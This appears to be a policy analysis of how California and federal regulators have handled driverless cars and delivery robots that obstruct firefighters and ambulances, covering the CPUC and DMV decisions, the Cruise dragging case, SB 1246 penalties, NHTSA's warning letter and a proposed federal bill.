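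Under a 2020 CPUC decision, a company's passenger safety plan must explain how it will protect riders in a driverless car, help them find the right car, answer their calls and serve people with disabilities. According to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, a letter from the CPUC's licensing manager (Huneycutt, 2026), the plan must also cover "unsafe scenarios" inside and outside the car, and the commission gives a hostile person as an example. None of these items requires a company to show that its cars keep out of firefighters' way. The CPUC's quarterly reports also focus on passenger service.

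### The request and the objections in 2023

According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco and in part of San Mateo County, including in rain and fog and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. Cruise could already charge for driverless rides in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and wanted to do so throughout the city at all hours.

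Cruise and Waymo were already allowed to give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023), so refusing the fare permits would have left the cars on the streets. But fares give a company a reason to add cars, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had told investors in July 2023 that San Francisco could handle several thousand of the company's vehicles. Mission Local estimated that this was perhaps ten times the number Cruise had.

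San Francisco asked the CPUC to keep driverless service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleets grow only in steps. Before each step, the companies would have had to publish performance figures for at least 30 days of public review. Los Angeles wanted uniform performance standards first, and the California Transit Association wanted companies to report the lanes they blocked. SFMTA added that the commission had just begun work on new reporting rules, and that it made no sense to approve either company before the rules were finished.

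San Francisco admitted that most of the incidents it had documented by January 2023 did not involve Waymo, which weakened its case. The city said it lacked the public data to tell whether Waymo's cars were better or had simply driven less. By August, Waymo's cars appeared in many more of the fire department's reports.

Waymo replied that the DMV decides where and when its cars may drive, and that unplanned stops were a new issue that did not belong in this kind of application. It also argued that cities could deal with traffic problems through ordinary enforcement. This second argument was the least convincing part of its reply, because police had no practical way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation until the law changed in July 2026.

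The procedure favoured the companies. Waymo had applied by advice letter, a written request that CPUC staff check against standards the commission has already set. Under the commission's rules, a protest cannot reopen an earlier decision or rely only on policy objections. Staff concluded that San Francisco's arguments were not proper grounds for a protest, treated its filing as a "response", and found Waymo's application complete. Thirty-eight organisations and politicians wrote in support, including disability groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the San Francisco firefighters' toy charity.

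### Why the commissioners approved it

On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved both requests by three votes to one. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. He voted for approval because he believed the technology could make roads safer, and he expected companies and first responders to resolve problems together as they arose. Genevieve Shiroma voted against, arguing that the commission knew too little about why the cars were interfering with emergency crews.

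The approving commissioners wrote that they were "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown", and promised to take up first responders' complaints in a later rulemaking. The resulting requirements would also apply to permits already granted. The commissioners could also modify, suspend or revoke either company's authority.

The approval is hard to fault by the standards of 2020, because Waymo had supplied every document they required. But the commission had set those standards itself, more than a year before the first report in the fire department's file. State law also makes it responsible for promoting the safety of the public, not just that of passengers. As a condition of approval, it could have required companies to report every fire engine their vehicles blocked. This would have been a small burden on the companies and would have given Reynolds some of the data he said was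 missing.

San Francisco applied for a rehearing of the Waymo decision on 11 September. The city argued that the advice letter process was too informal for a dispute about public safety, that the CPUC had failed its legal duty to protect the public, and that it should have studied the environmental effects of a large driverless fleet. The city had already asked the CPUC to suspend the approval in the meantime. It also pointed out that most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls, so a company's hotline was of limited use to a crew dealing with one of its cars.

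That November the commission modified its resolution but left Waymo's permit in place. The city then took the dispute to the state Court of Appeal, and Waymo kept carrying paying passengers. The commission also rejected Los Angeles's challenge after Waymo extended its service there in 2024 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150*, 2024).

### What the DMV did about Cruise

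A week after the vote, at about 10 p.m. on 17 August, a fire engine on its way to an emergency collided with a Cruise car at Polk and Turk Streets. The car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that were not severe. Cruise said that its car had a green light and recognised the engine almost as soon as it came into view. But buildings hid the engine until it was close, and its driver had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, so the car braked too late to avoid the collision.

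The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated this and other recent incidents. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, when the collision had happened. The DMV's rules at the time let it suspend or revoke a commercial permit but included no procedure for capping a fleet, so it needed the company's agreement. Cruise had good reason to agree, since the DMV might otherwise have suspended its permit.

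On 2 October a human driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. An arriving ambulance crew would want the lane cleared after most collisions, but in this case clearing it badly injured someone. That is a reason not to simply tell developers to make their cars leave faster.

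The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that the video Cruise showed its officials the day after the crash stopped at the point where the car first came to a halt, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

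Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had internet connection problems. The staff had not described the dragging to the regulators. The firm found no proof that the staff had intended to deceive, but it was working for Cruise. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash, and it paid the CPUC a penalty for not being candid with that agency.

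Only the fleet cut had much to do with emergency response, and even that followed a collision. The suspension concerned one pedestrian and what Cruise told officials about her. The DMV did not order Cruise to keep its cars away from hoses or fire stations, although the fire department had by then reported dozens of such incidents. The suspension still helped firefighters greatly, because it removed the cars involved in most of their reports. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

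This makes Cruise a poor precedent for a company that reports honestly to regulators and whose cars obstruct emergency crews but hit nobody. Another manufacturer could reasonably have concluded that it had to avoid serious crashes and fully disclose any that occurred, but that blocking fire engines would bring it little more than bad publicity.

### The power to limit a permit

The rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 give it more ways to restrict driverless fleets. It can now reduce the number of cars in an area, limit their speed or hours, close a type of road to them, or bar them from operating in certain places or weather. It can also require a human test driver or other staff in the car. For less urgent problems, it normally has to give 30 days' notice before imposing a restriction, and the company can ask for a hearing.

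If operations pose an imminent hazard, the DMV can impose a restriction immediately, and requesting a hearing does not pause it. The DMV can also immediately suspend the permit of a company that misrepresents safety information, as it did to Cruise. The section on immediate restrictions applies to commercial permits but mistakenly describes the hazard as one arising from "testing". A company could try to exploit this error, though another section allows an immediate restriction when the commercial service itself is the hazard.

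These powers were not yet in force during the blackout. The DMV published its first draft rules in April 2025, and public comments on the first revision closed on 18 December, two days before the power failed, according to the California DMV. It published a second revision in January 2026. The department could have used its older powers in response to the blackout, or its new ones in response to the Fourth of July, but there is no public sign that it limited Waymo's permits after either event.

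Both known uses of the power concern freeways. After Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, the DMV imposed restrictions and the company made corrections, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). In the second week of November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break.

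The order that followed took effect on 11 November, two days after the cars entered the closure, and became public on the 17th. It covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo went further than the order and stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

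Groveman named the construction zones as the reason for finding an imminent hazard, but said the traffic break also contributed to the order. This is the clearest case so far of California restricting a permit partly because a driverless car did not follow an officer's direction. The restriction fits the problem well because it removes the cars from the roads where they were failing and leaves the rest of the service running.

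The restriction may, however, move some of the risk to city streets. A passenger going from the airport to downtown San Francisco can still take a Waymo, but the car will now spend the whole trip on ordinary roads, where it is more likely to meet a fire engine. The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied from the company's data that the problem is fixed. Its rules do not require it to consult the Highway Patrol or a fire department first, even though their crews would be the first to find out if the fix did not work.

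### The CPUC since the blackout

The CPUC's next decision on Waymo shows how both agencies can leave an objection about emergencies unaddressed. On 21 November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout, the DMV approved more of Northern and Southern California for Waymo's driverless service. In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a matching passenger safety plan. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout as an example.

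CPUC staff ruled the objection out of scope. They wrote that whether the cars could operate safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV, which had given its approval before the blackout. The transit agency also wanted local governments to have a say in whether driverless services could enter their areas. Staff replied that this belonged in a rulemaking, because the commission had already settled the conditions for a permit in 2020. Huneycutt approved the expansion on 14 August, six weeks after Waymo cars brought traffic near the Presidio to a standstill.

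The staff took some account of the blackout. In May they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident response teams, its ways of limiting the effects and its messages to passengers. The review took six and a half months, compared with about six weeks for the 2024 expansion and eight for the one in 2025. But the staff's questions were mainly about riders, who can be safe in a car that is blocking an ambulance.

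The commission's current rulemaking, R.25-08-013, is supposed to settle these wider questions. It was still in progress in August 2026, three years after the commissioners promised to address first responders' concerns through rulemaking. Staff were still judging expansions by the 2020 standards. In October, ride-hail drivers and local officials urged the CPUC to hand regulation to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

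The rulemaking would be the natural place to require the tested emergency plan SFMTA has asked for, one that grows with the fleet. The commission could tie the number of cars a company may run to the results of the latest exercise. This would fill the gap in the DMV's rules, which require a company to get approval to expand into a new suburb but not to add a thousand cars in an area it already serves.

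### Fast after a crash, slow over obstructions

The state has responded to different kinds of trouble at very different speeds.

| What happened | What regulators did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters began reporting obstructions in April 2022 | The CPUC let both companies expand | 16 months |
| A fire engine and a Cruise car collided on 17 August 2023 | The DMV had Cruise halve its fleet | 1 day |
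| A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits | 22 days |
| Waymo cars stopped across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 | CPUC staff asked about rider safety while reviewing an expansion, then approved it | Over 4 months to the question |
| Waymo cars entered a freeway closure on 9 November 2026 | The DMV barred Waymo from freeways | 2 days |

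Part of the difference is reasonable. A car that drives at speed among road workers may kill someone immediately, while most blocked fire engines find another route. Regulators also find it easier to act on one serious event with video than on dozens of short forms, each describing a delay of a few minutes. But the risk from these delays adds up, and a regulator that waits for a death before acting may wait a long time, because it is hard to show that a delay caused one.

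Before 2026 the DMV's main penalty, shutting down a company's whole service, was also too severe for small failures. Officials were unlikely to use it because a car had held up a rescue crew for four minutes, so the threat gave companies little reason to fix such failures.

The new restrictions are small enough for the DMV to use in practice. When Waymo cars blocked Engine 2 in its station twice in three days in June 2023, the DMV could have used such a power to keep them off that block of Powell Street until the company fixed the fault. If a company's cars kept obstructing crews at busy times, the department could cut its fleet by a tenth during those hours. The power would work better if the DMV published a scale matching the number of confirmed obstructions to a specific restriction, because companies would then know the consequences in advance. The DMV has not yet used its power in this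 way.

San Francisco can only send the state its evidence and wait for a decision. The DMV's rules require a manufacturer to notify local authorities of its operating area, start date and hours, and every public road its cars will use, but the city cannot refuse the operation. If a car blocks a street, the city's firefighters are delayed and its dispatchers make the calls, while officials in Sacramento decide whether to take action on the permit.

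Companies have a fair argument against giving each city a veto. Waymo's service around San Francisco Bay crosses many city boundaries, so if each city had a veto, a ride could become illegal partway through. Local officials may also have other motives. San Diego's transit agency, which regulates taxis, objected to Waymo's expansion partly because the taxi trade would lose business. The CPUC avoided both problems when it rejected a municipal veto in 2020.

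Local officials are still seeking control over driverless vehicles. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported renewed calls for it in November after the freeway order and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. A narrower right might give cities most of what they need. A fire chief could ask the DMV for a specific restriction, such as keeping cars away from a station or reducing the fleet during a festival. The department would then have, say, ten days to grant it or publish its reasons for refusing. The state would still decide, but it could no longer leave a fire department's reports unanswered for 16 months.

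## Incident data, citations and fines

The DMV can restrict a fleet for obstructing emergency crews only if it learns about the obstructions, and for years companies had to report crashes but not blocked fire engines. Suppose a Waymo car meets a fire engine head-on in a narrow San Francisco street, stops, and blocks it for six minutes until a remote assistant gets the car to back up. Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026 that fire crews have met cars in this position. He said the car detects the siren and stops.

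### Who records a blocked fire engine

The officer on the engine writes a report for a deputy chief, who collects the reports and discusses them with the company. Elias said the department had 31 of these reports. He did not say what period they covered, so it is unclear whether crews have less trouble than in 2023, when the total passed 75 by September. The discussions may well lead to software fixes, but they don't give a regulator access to the reports.

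If the crew asked a dispatcher to phone Waymo, the 911 centre also has a log of the call. Waymo should have the fullest record, including where the car stopped, when it signalled for help and when it moved.

Companies now have to report some of that information to the state. The DMV's 2026 rules updated the reporting requirements for system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking, and expanded those for collisions, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 1246. A stop counts as an immobilization only if it needs human intervention. If the car had backed up by itself after six minutes, the stop would not have counted, even though it would have delayed the fire engine just as long.

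Comparing companies' totals requires knowing whether they include stops that a remote assistant ended. On the evening of the December 2025 blackout, for example, there were about 25 times as many long stops as retrievals.

The six-minute stop would not appear in federal crash data, because the car hit nothing. Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a bill in 2025 that would also make companies report unplanned stoppages and miles travelled, according to NBC Bay Area's *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police, public transit* (2025). Regulators could then calculate each company's unplanned stops per mile, which San Francisco could not do from its own reports in 2023.

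### Quarterly figures from 2028

SB 1246 should give the public its first regular data on how companies respond to obstructions. From July 2028, it requires manufacturers to record how quickly their technicians respond, as well as their responses to immobilizations, obstructions, crashes, emergencies, fleetwide failures and requests from emergency officials. The DMV gets the records every quarter and must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer on its website. It may also share the records with the CPUC.

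According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill called for monthly data and would have required both agencies to post summaries. Quarterly figures are frequent enough to show a trend, but a city that wants to fix a problem before its next big event may have to wait months for them.

The six-minute stop would appear only as one more incident in a total. A reader might learn, for example, that Waymo's cars had obstructed traffic 400 times in a quarter, but not that one of them had held up a crew on its way to a fire. Averages could also hide the longest waits. If technicians reach 99 cars in 10 minutes each and the last car in two hours, the average is about 11 minutes. The DMV could avoid this by publishing the slowest tenth of response times alongside the average.

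It also needs to define when a response begins. Cruise and Waymo presented average response times in 2023 without explaining when they started timing them, and SB 1246 doesn't settle the question. But manufacturers must submit their records "in a manner acceptable to the department", so the DMV can require them to list when an official asked for help, a technician arrived and the car moved.

In a resolution on supporting the bill and seeking amendments, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) noted the new data on response times, immobilizations and obstructions. The enacted version does not entitle cities to the underlying records. That is a missed opportunity, because a 911 centre could compare those records with its own call logs and find any incidents the company had left out.

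### The notice of noncompliance

In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car block a fire engine can issue a notice of AV noncompliance. The Legislature created these notices in AB 1777 for alleged violations of the state Vehicle Code, or of local traffic ordinances adopted under it, while a car is driving itself.

According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer at a traffic stop may tell the company's remote operator that a notice of noncompliance is coming. The officer then leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. In other circumstances, the officer sends it to the address in the company's first responder interaction plan. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer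 marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed to put others at risk of injury.

The company only has to pass on the notice by these deadlines, not explain or fix the fault. If it misses them, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its driverless permit. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told the Miami Herald that the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what, if anything, the company must do. The memo sets no deadline for that decision.

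The notices carry no ordinary traffic fine like the $490 a human driver would pay for failing to yield, though they are popularly called "traffic tickets," as in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

The lack of a fine can be defended. A $490 fine would have little effect on a company with thousands of cars, whereas a DMV investigation could lead to a change in the software that every car runs, or to a restriction like November's freeway ban. Groveman said the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. The notices only work if the DMV follows up on them, and neither its memo nor SB 1246 requires it to publish how many officers have issued since July 2026 or what came of them. The number of notices would be a poor measure of safety anyway, because it would depend on how many officers knew about the form and had time to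 fill it in.

The procedure also suits traffic stops better than fires. Only a peace officer can issue a notice, so a fire captain can't get one issued unless police saw the violation. Leaving the notice in an empty car may also lead to a dispute about when the company received it, particularly if nobody opens the holder on the sun visor until the car returns to its depot. Police could avoid this by emailing a copy to the company and the DMV at the same time, which would also let the DMV check that the company had forwarded the notice.

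### The 30-minute threshold

From July 2028, section 38806 of SB 1246's chaptered text will allow a city attorney or county counsel to sue for up to $5,000 for each violation of the duty to dispatch technicians. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial driverless vehicle that obstructs or interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The money goes to the city or county that sues, and the violation is not a crime.

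The 30-minute period runs "from the moment an emergency response official requests a local incident technician", not from when the car blocks the road, so it never starts if nobody requests one.

| What happens | Possible penalty |
|---|---|
| A car blocks a crew for 6 minutes, and nobody requests a technician | No $10,000 penalty; up to $5,000 if the company should have sent a technician and did not |
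| A car blocks a crew for 29 minutes after a request, and the technician set out at once | None |
| A car blocks a crew for 29 minutes after a request, and the company was slow to send anyone | Up to $5,000 |
| A car blocks a crew for 20 minutes before a request and 29 minutes after it | No $10,000 penalty, despite a 49-minute blockage |
| A car blocks a crew for 31 minutes after a request | Up to $10,000, and up to $5,000 more if the company was slow to send anyone |

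In much less than half an hour, a fire can spread from one room through a building, and the outcome of a cardiac arrest is usually decided.

Even the 40-minute ambulance delay during the December 2025 blackout might not have drawn the larger penalty. If a court had treated the city's first hotline call about the car, at 5:28 p.m., as a request for a technician, the threshold would have passed at 5:58. City staff were still asking for help at 5:55, so the penalty might have depended on a few minutes that had little to do with the patient.

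The threshold also gives a company with several stuck cars an incentive to leave those already past it until last. If one car has been blocking a crew for 25 minutes since the request and another for 45, a company that wanted only to limit its penalties would send its technician to the first, because the maximum penalty for the second has already stopped rising. Judges can weaken this incentive, because the law requires courts to consider how long the violation lasted, what it caused and whether the company had done it before. They may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

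The fines and penalties are small for a company of Waymo's size. Waymo's cars received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 19 July 2026, with fines totaling nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). If the penalty had applied during the blackout, and all three cars that obstructed emergency crews had passed the 30-minute mark, a court could have imposed at most $30,000 under that provision.

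Cities may not find such cases worth bringing either. At $200 an hour, 50 hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as a $10,000 penalty would bring in. City attorneys will probably wait until they can combine several violations in one suit, which would also help them show that a company failed repeatedly.

Still, some grace period makes sense. A technician has to get through traffic to reach a stopped car, and many stops end within a minute or two. A request to a company also leaves a record that both sides can check, whereas they could dispute when a car began to obstruct a ladder truck. Fining companies for every second would also give them a reason to make their cars move before the software had worked out what was around them, a danger that the Cruise dragging case had already shown.

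None of this requires a 30-minute grace period. A draft of SB 1246 described by the California Legislature required technicians to reach the scene within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, which allowed for occasional traffic jams. Legislators could also have made the penalty grow with the length of the blockage, which would have given companies a reason to hurry throughout. At $250 for each minute after the tenth, a 29-minute blockage would cost a company $4,750 and a 50-minute one $10,000.

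The bill became more lenient before it passed. An earlier version, which included monthly reporting, set penalties of $1,000 to $10,000 for obstructing vehicles. The enacted law has no minimum penalty, so a court can find a violation and award the city almost nothing.

### San Francisco's proposed fee

Rather than wait for the state, San Francisco was preparing its own law in July 2026 to charge companies when their cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. ABC7 San Francisco described the proposal as a fine, but Supervisor Connie Chan, who was working on it, called it a "cost recovery fee". The city attorney was drafting the law. Chan's office expected to present it to the Board of Supervisors in the coming months and hoped it would take effect before the end of the year.

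Lawmakers probably chose a fee over a fine for legal reasons. California reserves most traffic rules for the state, so companies could challenge a city that created its own fine for blocking a fire engine. A charge for the city's costs may be easier to defend, and there is a precedent in state law, which already lets public agencies bill drunk drivers for the emergency responses they cause. SB 1246 also preserves cities' other enforcement powers, but the only new one it gives them is the right to sue.

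But a fee based on costs would not reflect the harm. If an engine has a crew of four and each firefighter costs the city $100 an hour, six lost minutes cost $40. The bill for a false alarm would be higher, because a crew drives to the scene and back, but an unnecessary trip is usually less serious than a delay on the way to a real fire. The proposal might do more good through its other stated goal, identifying the risks that faulty driverless technology creates. To charge a company, the city would have to record who was delayed and for how long, which would produce better data than it has now.

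On 14 September, San Diego's council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). When San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, appeared with Mullin in late July, the CPUC and the DMV had not publicly responded to his calls for tighter regulation, Mission Local reported.

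### NHTSA's warning to developers

The federal government can order nationwide recalls, but its main public response to these obstructions so far has been a letter. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to driverless developers that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous several months. He said cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters and driven into emergency scenes, but he did not name any companies, describe individual cases or give a total.

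Morrison told developers to "immediately focus their resources" on the problem. Apart from the July meetings, the letter set no deadlines, and it did not define what a working fix would have to achieve. It also did not ask for written replies, which the public could have used to check whether the companies kept their promises.

In the letter, Morrison pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. Driverless companies face a different kind of enforcement at the federal level, where NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update to the whole fleet, which could fix an obstruction problem more thoroughly than tickets. But investigators first have to show that the stops come from a defect in the car, which is harder when they result from a shortage of remote staff during a blackout.

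Waymo's November recall, over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, is the kind of action Morrison asked for. It is weak evidence that the letter worked, because the failures themselves also gave the company a reason to act. Fewer obstructions per mile would be better evidence, but NHTSA would need to collect data on stops to measure that.

The performance standards that NHTSA has begun developing must meet the "strict objectivity requirements" of federal vehicle safety law, so each one needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. Engineers can write such a test fairly easily for braking distance, but it is much harder for an emergency scene, where the correct response may depend on which way a firefighter is looking.

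### Mullin's bill on emergency response

Rep. Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would extend several of California's duties nationwide. Lurie and San Francisco's fire and police chiefs joined Mullin to announce it, according to his office's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026).

The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline and respond to callers within 30 seconds, starting no later than 90 days after the bill becomes law. Within 180 days, or before it starts operating if that is later, each company would also have to file an emergency response guide and a short rescue sheet in a uniform format. The Department of Transportation would post every company's documents on one searchable website that works on a phone, and local agencies would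 receive revised versions within five days of the company filing them.

Mullin's bill would set stricter rules on avoidance areas than California's, which limit only how long a company can take to issue its order. The bill would bar a company from operating a car with no human driver unless the company complied with a geofence notice within two minutes of an official issuing it. A car already inside the area could keep driving only to leave it. The bill defines a notice as a "request", but companies could not lawfully ignore it.

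A notice could last up to 72 hours, and officials could cancel or renew it. It could also cover a "safety hazard" that is not an emergency or disaster, so a city might be able to use one for a crowded fireworks display, which California's definition of an emergency probably excludes. Driverless cars would have to obey any emergency order that applies to human drivers.

A national standard for how responders enter, move and disable the cars would take longer. Regulators would have two years to write it and companies another year to comply, with a possible one-year exemption for cars already on the road. Crews might therefore wait four years after the bill became law for a procedure that worked on every car.

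Mullin's proposal would enforce these duties through the civil penalties in federal vehicle safety law, which allow up to $21,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. It has no 30-minute wait. A company that took a minute to answer one emergency call could in theory face a larger penalty than California allows for blocking an ambulance for an hour.

The bill's definition of an "unplanned stoppage event" covers a car stuck in a traffic lane until remote staff help it and any stop that interferes with first responders. But the bill does not require companies to report how often these events occur, although Mullin's 2025 bill was intended to require those reports. The company's guide would still have to explain how responders can preserve and obtain video after an incident. Those instructions could have helped San Francisco in August 2023, when Cruise chose which footage of the disputed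 ambulance delay to show.

PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10033, with the status "introduced". If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Mullin will have to reintroduce it.

### When federal law overrides state rules

Companies have long argued that the federal government should decide how driverless cars are built. In January 2025 they urged the Department of Transportation to "assert its responsibility over the design, construction, and performance" of the cars, according to *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Shepardson, 2025). This argument rests on preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

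Federal vehicle safety law states the rule explicitly. If a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not have its own standard for the same aspect unless the two are identical. This applies only while the federal standard is in effect. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court let people sue over trucks that lacked antilock brakes because an earlier ruling had suspended the federal standard that might have blocked their claims.

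NHTSA has not yet issued a standard for how a driverless car must respond to a fire engine, so this clause currently poses little threat to California's rules on the subject. Morrison's letter does not change that, nor would voluntary guidance, because neither is a safety standard. But if the agency completes a performance standard for emergency scenes, a stricter California requirement on the same point could become unenforceable.

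Federal law can also override state rules that obstruct a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a 1987 car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. A company like Zoox could make a similar argument if NHTSA deliberately allowed cars without steering wheels and a state then required them. California's legislators avoided that dispute when they dropped the emergency steering wheel requirement from SB 1246.

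Some of the remaining California rules are more open to legal challenge than others. The voice device that AB 1777 requires in each car and the remote neutral function that SB 1246 requires in cars without manual controls affect how a company builds its vehicles, while rules on answering a telephone, sending a technician or forwarding a police notice affect how it runs its business. Legislators seem to have expected a challenge, since they declared in SB 1246's opening findings that licensing drivers, operating vehicles safely and controlling traffic are traditional state powers. A court would give that declaration some weight but would still look at what each rule requires.

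Mullin's bill does not mention preemption. It calls its requirements "minimum standards", which suggests that states could go further. The explicit preemption clause in vehicle safety law probably would not apply, because regulators would issue the new standard under a separate act. A company could still argue that a different state procedure for moving a car defeated the purpose of a uniform one. Congress could prevent years of litigation by adding a sentence that lets states keep stricter emergency rules.

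## What carries over to delivery robots, drones and software agents

Emergency crews also have to deal with delivery robots, drones and driverless trucks, which have no driver on board to take orders. Experience with driverless cars suggests six questions about each. Can the machine recognise an official's order, and can the official reach a human who is responsible for it? Can officials keep it out of an area? Can someone at the scene stop or move it? Does anyone record its failures, and can anyone compel its operator to fix them?

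The same questions apply to software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision), but the comparison with a car in the road is much weaker.

| Question | Pavement delivery robot | Drone | Driverless truck in California | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises an order? | Some models respond to barriers and hand signals | Rarely; the order goes to the pilot | Remote staff must follow responders' directions on detours | It can read an order but may not be able to tell whether it is genuine |
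| Responsible human? | Some cities require a phone number on the robot | Most drones must broadcast the pilot's position or take-off point | A hotline that staff must answer within 30 seconds | Researchers have proposed identifiers |
| Kept out of an area? | Los Angeles can order robots out | Flight restrictions, which a pilot can ignore | Emergency geofencing messages | The owner of a website or system can block it |
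| Stopped or moved on the spot? | A crew can often lift it | Usually not | Only with the company's help | Whoever runs the computer can stop that copy |
| Failures recorded? | Collisions in some cities, obstructions seldom | Some injuries and damage | Stops that need human intervention | Mostly in private logs |
| Operator compelled? | City permits and small fines | Federal fines and prosecution | State permits, and civil penalties from 2028 | Only if officials can identify the operator |

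### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are wheeled boxes, many the size of a picnic cooler, that carry meals along the pavement. In Jersey City, New Jersey, one drove under chest-high caution tape into a fire scene while the crew was taking down a 35-foot ladder. Battalion Chief Richard Gorman described the incident in 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*. His officers were looking up to keep the tip of the ladder away from power lines when a firefighter pointed out the robot, and they stopped all movement. The robot kept turning back and forth, looking for a way out, until the crew carried the ladder back to the truck and moved a hose off the pavement.

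The robot company's logistics manager told the department that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone. Tape at chest height is easy for a person to see but passes above a robot's sensors, so crews may have to place markers low enough for the shortest machine likely to enter the scene. That won't help in the first few minutes, before anyone has put out cones.

Gorman also found that remote help was slow because staff first try to work out how the robot got into trouble. In his checklist, crews keep saving lives, inform the incident commander, try a stop gesture, immobilise the robot if necessary, check its battery, move it away and, last, notify people outside the scene. That order is sensible for a machine that crews can handle themselves.

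Delivery robots in Los Angeles have encountered emergency responders several times. In April 2026, two robots stopped beside police officers, firefighters and paramedics who were helping a man in Hollywood. One backed out after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the crew wheeled the man away on a stretcher, according to Landymore's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*. Another robot paused in the road and held up a fire engine with its siren on for about five seconds. The Autopian's *Emergency Vehicles Should Be Equipped To Just Run Over Delivery Robots* suggested, half in jest, fitting fire engines with a plastic version of a locomotive's cowcatcher.

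An ambulance carrying a patient collided with a food delivery robot in Hollywood on 23 January 2026. The patient, who was not in critical condition, had to transfer to a second ambulance, according to ABC7's *Ambulance carrying patient crashes into food delivery robot in Hollywood* (2026). CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* identified the robot as one of Coco's. Neither report explains who was at fault.

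Robots in one fleet can also fail at the same time, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout. On 31 August 2026 a cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement after what the company called a deployment error made several of them reroute at once as they left their station (ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026)).

These accounts show that robots get in the way of emergency crews, but not how often. The closest thing to a count comes from a petition to pause Chicago's robot programme. More than 350 people had submitted incident reports through it by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). People who visit a petition's website are not a neutral sample, and the total doesn't show how many incidents involved an emergency.

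### What city permits require

Cities have much more power over delivery robots than over robotaxis. San Francisco cannot limit how many cars Waymo runs, but its testing permits for delivery robots cover at most three robots per company and nine citywide, according to San Francisco Public Works. Under the Los Angeles Municipal Code (2023), the city can suspend or revoke an operator's permit, or reduce the number of robots the permit covers.

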